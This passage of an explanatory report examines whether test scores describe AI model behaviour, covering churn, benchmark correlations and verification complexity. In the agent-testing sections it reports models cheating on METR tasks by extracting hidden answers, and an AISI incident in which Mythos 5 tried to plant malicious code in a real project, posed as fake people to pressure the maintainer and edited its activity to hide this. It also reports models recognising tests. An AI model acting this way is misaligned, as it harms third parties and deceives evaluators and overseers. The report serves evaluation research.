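When b and c are equal, accuracy stays the same however large the churn is. In the most extreme case, on a 198-question test of one subject, the compressed model got 34 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 34 right that the original had got wrong. Its accuracy was the same as the original's, but its churn was 34%. Churn was typically about 7% among the 145 comparisons with identical accuracy.

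Over all 1,707 comparisons, the median churn was 12.0% and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points. Newer compression methods did better on both measures. The median churn was 13.7% for community-made compressions of models from 2023 and 4.8% for one company's more recent releases. But in both groups, churn was about five times the change in accuracy.

Two compressed versions of one model can be even harder to tell apart by their scores. Singh compressed Qwen2.5-7B with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, and tested both versions on 1,000 of the school maths problems. Over five repetitions, the GPTQ version averaged 74.28% accuracy and the AWQ version 73.70%. Only the GPTQ version was right on 9.12% of the problems, and only the AWQ version was right on another 8.54%. The churn was therefore 17.66%, about 30 times the difference in accuracy.

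This was the most extreme of eight such comparisons, and the median ratio across the eight was 12.7. Both methods use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. In five of the eight comparisons, using a different sample changed which method scored higher.

Churn also determines how many test items a developer needs to show that two models are equally accurate. Singh uses a standard test with a 5% chance of wrongly declaring them equivalent and an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if their true accuracies are the same. To show that the accuracies differ by less than m, the developer needs about

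n = 6.18 × churn / m²

items. For the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and a margin of two percentage points, this gives 6.18 × 0.1766 / 0.02², or about 2,730 items. The test had only 1,000. Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, and none of them stated a margin in advance or released the item-by-item results for the tests it relied on. The compressed models may still be as good as the claims suggest, but readers can't check.

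Churn isn't specific to language models, since the arithmetic would be the same for a decision tree. But it understates how much open-ended answers can change. When a question has only two possible answers, churn counts every disagreement between two models. Two language models can give different wrong answers, or both answer correctly but one politely and the other rudely, and churn counts neither difference.

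Chance can also produce churn. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model may get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. If it has a 90% chance of getting each item right, two independent runs will have a churn of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, on average. A tester who wants to know whether compression changed a model therefore has to switch off the randomness or measure how much the original model's results vary between runs.

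### Why an agent's steps matter

A test of an agent usually records whether it reached its goal, such as repairing a program or finding a hidden file. But an agent, unlike a static classifier, takes actions before it reaches that goal. One agent might open the file with a password the tester supplied, while another tricks someone into revealing theirs. Both would pass the test, even though the difference would matter a great deal to the people they dealt with.

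An agent that chooses among ten actions at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible action sequences, and a pass or fail mark sorts them into only two groups. As with prompts, most of these sequences are pointless, so the problem is smaller than the raw count implies. But an agent's early actions change what it sees later, so a small difference at the start can lead to a situation that no tester thought of.

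Small risks also add up over a long task. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of doing something its user has forbidden, independently of the other steps. Over 500 steps, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

### Three scores from the same runs

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had to decide how much the steps should count when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that an agent completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can run.

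GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a fault in the test or used a method that the task forbade. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests. METR then calculated the time horizon in three ways:

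| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Someone who knew only whether each final answer passed would have calculated the highest, because a pass or fail mark doesn't show that the model cheated.

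None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make it look less capable than it is. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why that confidence interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't far ahead of the best existing models. It also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions.

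### What happened in the Institute's tests

In July 2026, agents in a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, took actions against real people outside the test. The agents were trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

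In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

A score that recorded only whether the agents solved the challenge would not have shown any of this. AISI found out because its security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

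10 in 122 is not a good estimate of how often such things happen elsewhere. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

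### Asking an agent and watching it act

A tester might try to predict such behaviour by asking the model whether it would be acceptable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and edited the model's summary of its work so far, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue, with a simulator in place of the internet.

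After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when the researchers let it proceed, it continued the attack in every sample, even after all 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Five of the six other models in this experiment also often attacked when they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question, because the researchers found a clear gap between words and actions in just three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. Still, a question-and-answer test would have given a much more reassuring picture of Mythos 5 than its actions did.

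Järviniemi and colleagues also created 100 simulated scenarios, each with a different cybersecurity challenge. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read its reasoning to see why it held back in the other runs:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
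| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be difficult, so it might attack more often where attacking was easy. The earlier experiment supports this. When the researchers started each model from the point Mythos 5 had reached just before submitting the code, GPT-5.5 often submitted it and Opus 5.5 did not. An agent that never gets into a dangerous situation in a test may still behave badly if someone puts it in one.

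The reasons in the table come from the models' own written reasoning, which may not accurately explain why they acted. Anthropic had accepted such reasoning in July, when it reported that its models had attacked real companies in other tests because they believed the targets were simulated. After re-running the models with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that its own claim had been too strong.

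Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which makes test results weaker evidence about ordinary use. In the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The newer Anthropic models suspected that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models attacked less because they were better behaved or because they suspected a test.

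In Anthropic's own simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two tests used different tasks and counted different actions. But a buyer who saw only one test's results would get a very different impression of the same model depending on which test it was.

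Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 before its release did not reveal such serious behaviour. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and with signs of both a simulation and the real internet. Anthropic added one after the incidents.

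## How well do test scores predict behaviour that was not tested?

Researchers tend to write up the cases in which a model with a good score turned out to have a problem, so we can't tell from them how often scores are misleading. Other researchers have tested hundreds or thousands of models on two datasets, and a model's score on the first often predicts its score on the second very closely. This is the best argument for trusting metrics on complex models.

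### Rebuilding ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade, so the classifiers' scores might have reflected those particular pictures rather than any general ability. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could.

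The researchers collected photographs uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Paid online workers saw the photographs in grids of 48 and picked those that showed a named class, such as a breed of dog. The researchers included some of the original test pictures in the grids to measure how often workers picked those. They then chose ten new photographs for each of the 1,000 classes, matching how often workers had picked the originals, and removed mistakes by hand.

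| Classifier | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (not a deep network) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points, far more than the one point that chance could explain with 10,000 pictures. But the ranking hardly changed. If developers had merely fitted their models to the old pictures, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, the better models lost slightly less, and a straight line described the relation well:

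new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

For ResNet-152, this gives 66.7%, close to the actual 67.0%. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern with a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, on which accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points.

The fall seems to have come from the choice of pictures. The researchers made two more ImageNet test sets from the same pool, using photographs that workers had picked more often. Average accuracy was 3.2 points lower than on the original test set for one and 2.1 points higher for the other. All three new sets contained correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. So the original scores predicted which classifiers would do better on new pictures, but not how accurate they would be.

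Recht and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Suppose each model has a skill s, each picture has a difficulty τ, and the model gets the picture right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the model's accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

If σ² = 1.25 and the mean difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5, the accuracy of a model with a skill of 1.5 falls from 84% to 75%, while that of a model with a skill of 3 falls only from 98% to 95%. Their ranking can't change, because each model has a single skill value. The researchers offer this as an illustration rather than the true explanation.

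### One line for old and new methods

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern under larger changes. They trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets and compared each model's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on data from another source. Before fitting a line, they applied the inverse of Φ, the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to both accuracies. This stretches the ends of the scale, so a rise from 98% to 99% becomes about eleven times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%.

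These are some of their results. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | New data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Test pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | The rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
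| Wildlife photographs (networks first trained on ImageNet) | Photographs from other cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (networks trained from scratch) | Photographs from other cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and kernel methods fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it. The deep networks did not scatter more widely than the simpler models, which is evidence against the view that metrics work for simple models and fail for complex ones.

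The line predicted accuracy much less well for some changes to the data. When the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures, R² fell to 0.44. They also tested networks that detect tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, using the Camelyon17 dataset. Networks with 95% accuracy at the hospitals in their training data had accuracies from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new hospital.

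### When a better score means a worse result

A model can also score better on familiar data because it relies on a shortcut that fails elsewhere. Suppose one classifier uses the background of a picture and is right on 95% of familiar pictures but 20% of new ones. Another uses the object's shape and is right on 90% of both. A developer who compares only their scores on familiar pictures will choose the first, which is usually wrong on new ones.

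Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern in the tumour data. They took ten networks and retrained the last layer of each 100 times, varying the random seed and the length of training. Among versions of the same network, higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals usually went with lower accuracy at the new one. The differences in accuracy at the familiar hospitals were small, but the pattern became obvious when they also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other. They also found inverse patterns in four of five other datasets.

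Earlier studies could easily have missed this inverse pattern, because it disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the longest-trained versions and plotted all ten networks together. A study that compares only the models developers normally produce may therefore find a more reassuring relation than one that deliberately includes unusual models.

Wrong labels in the training data can reverse the relation too. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which an object's region gave a misleading clue to its class. With correct labels, the networks that did better on familiar images also did better on new ones. After the researchers made many of the labels wrong, the relation reversed among networks that had trained until they matched every label: those that did better on familiar images did worse on new ones.

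A network can match a wrong label only by memorising details unrelated to the task, and its answers then change when those details change. Networks that stopped training before matching every label still showed a positive relation, though a weaker one. In a simulation with linear models and some wrong labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on new data, so the problem doesn't require a deep network.

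### What is a factor?

The tests described so far compare accuracy on one task under different conditions. For language models, researchers have asked whether scores on different tasks, such as school mathematics and programming, are also correlated.

Benchmark scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. If models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, a single number per model, called a factor, could replace most of the table. A factor would explain why the scores move together, though it is not observed directly. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains that *factor analysis* estimates it by separating the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most between models, without making that separation.

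If the scores on twelve benchmarks are each rescaled to have a variance of 1, the total variance is 12. If every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of r, the first principal component has a variance of 1 + 11r. Its share of the total is 1/12, or about 8%, when r is 0, and 9.69/12, or about 81%, when r is 0.79.

Real benchmarks come close to this. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores from a public leaderboard on which 96 model configurations had results for all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model with one setting for how much it reasons. The average rank correlation was 0.79 and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Other analyses, including Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026)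 and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, also found one dominant factor or component:

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79.4% |

The share depends on the models, the benchmarks and how missing scores are handled. It is almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), but only about half in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI had to fill in many missing scores with estimates from similar models.

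### Predicting a score from other scores

Ruan and colleagues found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variance in language models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating these components to success on agent tasks, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. The curve accurately predicted the agent scores of GPT-4, a much stronger model, from its benchmark results.

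The Epoch Capabilities Index gives each model a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which compares the results of models tested on the same benchmarks to place all models and benchmarks on one scale, so that even models with no benchmark in common can be compared. The index now combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI also publishes curves that convert a model's index score into its expected score on each benchmark.

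Zhu measured how accurate such predictions are for benchmarks that imitate paid work. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the average of the other eleven. The average accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81%, though the advantage disappeared when he used methods based on decision trees. The typical error with the average was 0.47 standard deviations, or about 7 points on a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models. That is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but often not to rank two models with similar scores.

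### Why do the scores move together?

The correlations arise partly because the tables mix old models with new ones. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds it predicts very little. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart raises correlations in the same way. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Removing the effect of date reduced that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to confirm a reduction.

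Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in earlier data was largely a proxy for model size. Krakauer found that the first component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models appeared. But the 64% figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence that abilities are separating.

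Epoch AI contrasts two explanations for whatever correlation remains. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all the tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world a model may do badly on an untested task that its developer never worked on, however high its other scores.

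Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in a second, smaller component. Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Several versions of Anthropic's Claude score highest, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". It is only borderline significant, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

### More accurate without being more human

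Nearly all the benchmarks in these analyses measure success at a task. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared accuracy with whether a model makes the same mistakes as people. They tested 45 vision models on tasks from Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes. In one task, each model had to recognise the objects in 80 silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories, as ten people had done in an earlier study.

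Error consistency measures shared mistakes, correcting for agreement by chance. Suppose a model and a person each label 80% of the pictures correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the pictures. If the actual figure is 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 were as consistent with people as people were with one another. The rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was 0.38. In 37% of pairs of models, the more accurate model was less consistent with people. For example, SigLIP was more accurate than people but shared few of their mistakes, while CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly as consistent with them as they were with each other.

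The figures for individual models are imprecise because the test used only 80 pictures, and the silhouettes test only one kind of perception. But the gap matters to a designer who wants to use a model instead of people to check whether a chart is easy to read. A more accurate model could be a worse substitute because it would read charts that confuse people.

### What a user can infer from the correlations

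All these correlations describe a population of models, but the claim that metrics fully describe behaviour is about every property of each model. Two classifiers with the same scores on both ImageNet tests may get different pictures right. Equally accurate networks can also get very different scores on stress tests, and language models with equal scores can disagree on many individual examples.

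A factor's share of the variance in benchmark scores does not measure how much of the models' behaviour it explains, because the analysis includes only what benchmarks score and only the ways in which models differ. If every model in the table gave the same dangerous advice about a medicine, that advice would add nothing to the variance, so even a factor that accounted for 100% of the variance would not reveal it.

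For some purposes, a user only needs to predict further scores. Suppose an ecologist has a million photographs from new wildlife cameras and wants to estimate how common each species is. She can use published scores to pick a few promising networks, preferably ones first trained on ImageNet, since the relation was closer for those. Their accuracy may differ on her photographs, so she labels 500 of them, chosen at random, and tests the networks on those. By Hoeffding's inequality, this gives each network's accuracy to within about six percentage points with 95% confidence. She may also need to correct for species that the network often confuses, but she doesn't need to know its answer for every possible photograph.

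She would need to know more if she used the network to alert rangers to poachers, who could look for clothing that stops this network from recognising them as people. Miller and colleagues show that in their mathematical model, the straight line depends on the new conditions being independent of the classifier. It can break down completely when an adversary who knows the classifier chooses those conditions.

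## Can other methods complete the description, and at what cost?

The ecologist can't tell from a sample of photographs whether any clothing would hide a poacher from her network, because the answer has to cover every possible picture of a poacher. For some kinds of model, a computer can answer questions about every possible input without trying the inputs one at a time. How long this takes depends on the kind of model, and researchers have proved theorems about the differences.

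### How hard is it to check every input?

Suppose a classifier has 50 yes-or-no features and we want to know whether any combination of them makes it answer "positive". There are 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵, so a computer that tried a million a second would need about 36 years to try them all. Each extra feature would double the time.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, doubling n quadruples the number of steps. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can confirm a "yes" in polynomial time once it is given a solution. Our question is in NP because anyone who has found a positive input can prove it by running the classifier on it. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time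 method for every problem in the class. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Their belief is about the worst case, so many individual problems may still be easy.

The question is easy to answer for a single decision tree, because a program can read every leaf. It is also easy for Naive Bayes with yes-or-no features, because the program can pick whichever value of each feature raises the total more, then check whether the total passes the threshold. The same method works for a support vector machine with a linear kernel, which has the same form.

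Finding an input with a total score above zero becomes hard when a model adds up the scores of many trees, as boosted trees do. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that this problem is NP-complete. They start from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, where a condition looks like "A or not B or C". For a list of 13 conditions, they build 13 trees, one for each condition. Each tree gives a score of −13 if its condition is false and +1 if it is true. The total is 13 if all the conditions are true, and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any is false. So the ensemble has a positive input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution.

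Each of these trees has only four leaves, and anyone could read one in seconds. The difficulty comes entirely from combining them.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) studies how to determine whether a neural network made of rectified units has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. For an aircraft's collision-avoidance network, the conditions might be that another aircraft is approaching from the left and that the network recommends turning left. If no input meets these conditions, the network never recommends a left turn in that situation.

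The problem is easy once we fix which units are on, because the output is then a weighted sum of the inputs. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by the same group, explains that the problem is NP-complete and that a solver may have to check every combination in the worst case. Reluplex avoids checking most of them by first solving the linear part of the problem without deciding which units are on. The researchers used it to check properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system called ACAS Xu. Each network had 300 units, so it had 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations.

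Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, add another difficulty because their input can have any length. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, ask whether a transformer that classifies texts accepts any text at all. They prove that this question is undecidable for a standard idealised kind of transformer, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case. If the transformer stores its numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, a program can always find the answer, but no polynomial-time method works for every such transformer, even if P = NP.

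Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, show why the search can take so long. They study simplified transformers in which each position in the text reads from just one other position at a time. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can have roughly 2 to the power 2ᴺ symbols, even though the transformer's description grows only polynomially with N. If N is 6, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ symbols. A tester who tried only shorter texts would conclude that the transformer rejected everything.

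Real transformers can process only a limited amount of text, which rules out such extreme cases. But even with a limit of n symbols, the question is still NP-complete if we measure running time against n.

| Model | Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Does any input get "positive"? | Polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | Does any input get "positive"? | Polynomial time |
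| Sum of many trees | Does any input get "positive"? | NP-complete |
| Network of rectified units | Does any input meet given linear conditions on inputs and outputs? | NP-complete |
| Transformer, limited length | Does it accept any text? | NP-complete |
| Transformer, any length, fixed number of digits | Does it accept any text? | No polynomial-time method |
| Idealised transformer, any length | Does it accept any text? | Undecidable |

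The theorems support the intuition that small trees and Naive Bayes are easier to describe than neural networks. But a sum of four-leaf trees is in the same class as a deep network, so depth doesn't separate the models that are easy to describe from those that are hard.

An NP-complete problem can also be manageable in practice. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote a program that finds the smallest change to an input that alters a tree ensemble's answer, and used it on classifiers of handwritten digits. The ensembles were about as accurate as the other models, which included logistic regression, a Gaussian kernel classifier and a three-layer neural network, but smaller changes were enough to alter the ensembles' answers.

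### Turning Naive Bayes into a diagram

Some questions about a Naive Bayes classifier are harder to answer than whether it labels any input "positive". One is whether rounding off its percentages would change any of its answers. Chan and Darwiche (2012), in *Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers*, answer such questions by converting the classifier into a decision diagram, which is like a decision tree except that different paths can merge.

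The program goes through the features in a fixed order and keeps a running total. Suppose that after ten words, one message has a total of 2.10 and another has 2.15. If no combination of the remaining words could put the two messages on different sides of the threshold, the program sends both paths to the same point in the diagram and draws the rest only once.

With n yes-or-no features, there are at most 2ᵏ different paths after the first k. The other n − k features have 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ combinations, and a running total can divide these into positive and negative in at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1 ways. The number of points in the diagram is therefore at most

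Σ min(2ᵏ, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ + 1), for k from 0 to n.

For 30 features, the limit is 98,317 points, compared with about a billion possible inputs. Chan and Darwiche also built diagrams for classifiers trained on real data, some of which had features with more than two values:

| Data | Features | Possible inputs | Points in the smallest diagram found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional votes | 16 | 65,536 | 396 |
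| Hepatitis | 19 | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 9,644 |
| Chess endgames | 36 | 10¹¹ | 59,905 |
| Mushrooms | 22 | 10¹⁴ | 43,638 |

A diagram with about 60,000 points took less than five seconds to build. A program can then count the inputs a classifier labels "positive", or check whether two classifiers always agree, in time proportional to the size of the diagrams.

The method can also show how much a classifier's numbers could change without affecting any answer. One of Chan and Darwiche's examples combines the results of three pregnancy tests and answers "yes" if the probability of pregnancy is at least 90%. It assumes that 87% of the people tested are pregnant. Changing that figure to anything from 68.4% to just under 97.0% would not change the classifier's answer for any of the eight combinations of results. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018) draws the same example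 as a diagram that a doctor could follow one test at a time.

The limit on the diagram's size still grows exponentially, doubling with every two extra features. Chan and Darwiche thought the method practical for up to about 50 features. For a spam filter with 50,000 words, the limit would be roughly 2²⁵⁰⁰⁰.

### Which model is easier depends on the question

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, weighted sums and ReLU networks on several questions about yes-or-no features. Naive Bayes with such features is a weighted sum.

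| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features alter this answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the answer? | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Do any k features guarantee the answer? | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many inputs get "positive"? | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

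In coNP-complete problems, a "no" answer is easy to confirm, so they are as hard as NP-complete problems in practice. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. #P-complete problems require counting the solutions rather than deciding whether one exists.

The third question is how to find a short reason for the model's answer. The three-word spam filter blocks a message that contains "free" and "meeting" but not "invoice". The word "free" is a sufficient reason, because the filter blocks every message that contains it. For a weighted sum, a program can find the shortest reason by ranking the features by their contribution to the answer and taking them from the top until they guarantee it. A tree has no such ranking, because the importance of one feature can depend on the others. Finding the shortest reason is therefore harder for a tree, even though people usually consider trees the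 easiest models to explain.

Counting the inputs that a model classifies as positive reverses this order, because it is easier for a tree than for a weighted sum. For a tree, a program can add up the number of inputs that reach each positive leaf. An exact count is as hard for a weighted sum as for a neural network, but there is a fast way to get a close estimate for a weighted sum and probably none for a network.

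Barceló and colleagues also compared shallow and deep networks. They used a finer scale of difficulty because all these questions are already hard for networks with a few layers. On that scale, finding the smallest change that alters an answer is harder for networks with 36 layers than for those with six. The proof limits the number of digits in the networks' weights and relies on an unproven assumption about the scale.

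These results measure computing time relative to the model's size, not how well people understand the model. A tree with a billion leaves counts as easy because a program can read them all, though no person could.

### How large a network can programs check?

Researchers have compared programs for checking neural networks in an annual competition since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, with 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which again compared the programs on speed and on how well they handle larger networks.

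The problems have become much larger since ACAS Xu. In 2022, the competition added VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million adjustable numbers. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty. A typical problem is to determine whether any small change to one picture can alter the network's answer. Most units may stay on, or stay off, under all these changes, which leaves few combinations to check. Checking all possible pictures would be far harder, even for a much smaller network.

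Many programs save time by calculating limits that the output can't exceed, rather than its exact range. If every value within those limits is safe, the network is safe. Otherwise, the result may be inconclusive. For example, suppose a network computes x − x for an input between 0 and 1. The output is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately calculates limits of −1 and 1.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) says such limits are harder to calculate for transformers, because transformers repeatedly multiply computed values together and convert scores into proportions. It calls work on checking transformers newer and more challenging than work on ordinary networks. Language models are also much larger than the competition's networks. GPT-3, released in 2020, already had 175 billion adjustable numbers.

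A program can verify a model's behaviour only when someone can state the question exactly, however fast the computer is. It can check, for example, whether a network ever recommends a left turn when certain distances and speeds lie within given ranges. But no one has a formula for the set of all pictures that show a poacher, or of all replies that would offend a grieving customer. For questions about those sets, people have to settle for methods that examine only some of a model's behaviour.

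### Groups and checklists

The simplest of these methods is to report results separately for each group, as Buolamwini and Gebru did for face recognition. Its main drawback is the amount of labelled data it requires. By Hoeffding's inequality, an evaluator needs 738 cases from a group to measure its accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Ten yes-or-no characteristics have 1,024 combinations, so measuring each combination this way takes about 756,000 cases. To be 95% confident that all 1,024 figures are that accurate, the evaluator needs about 2.2 million. Most evaluators can therefore check only a few groups, and they can't check a group that the data don't record.

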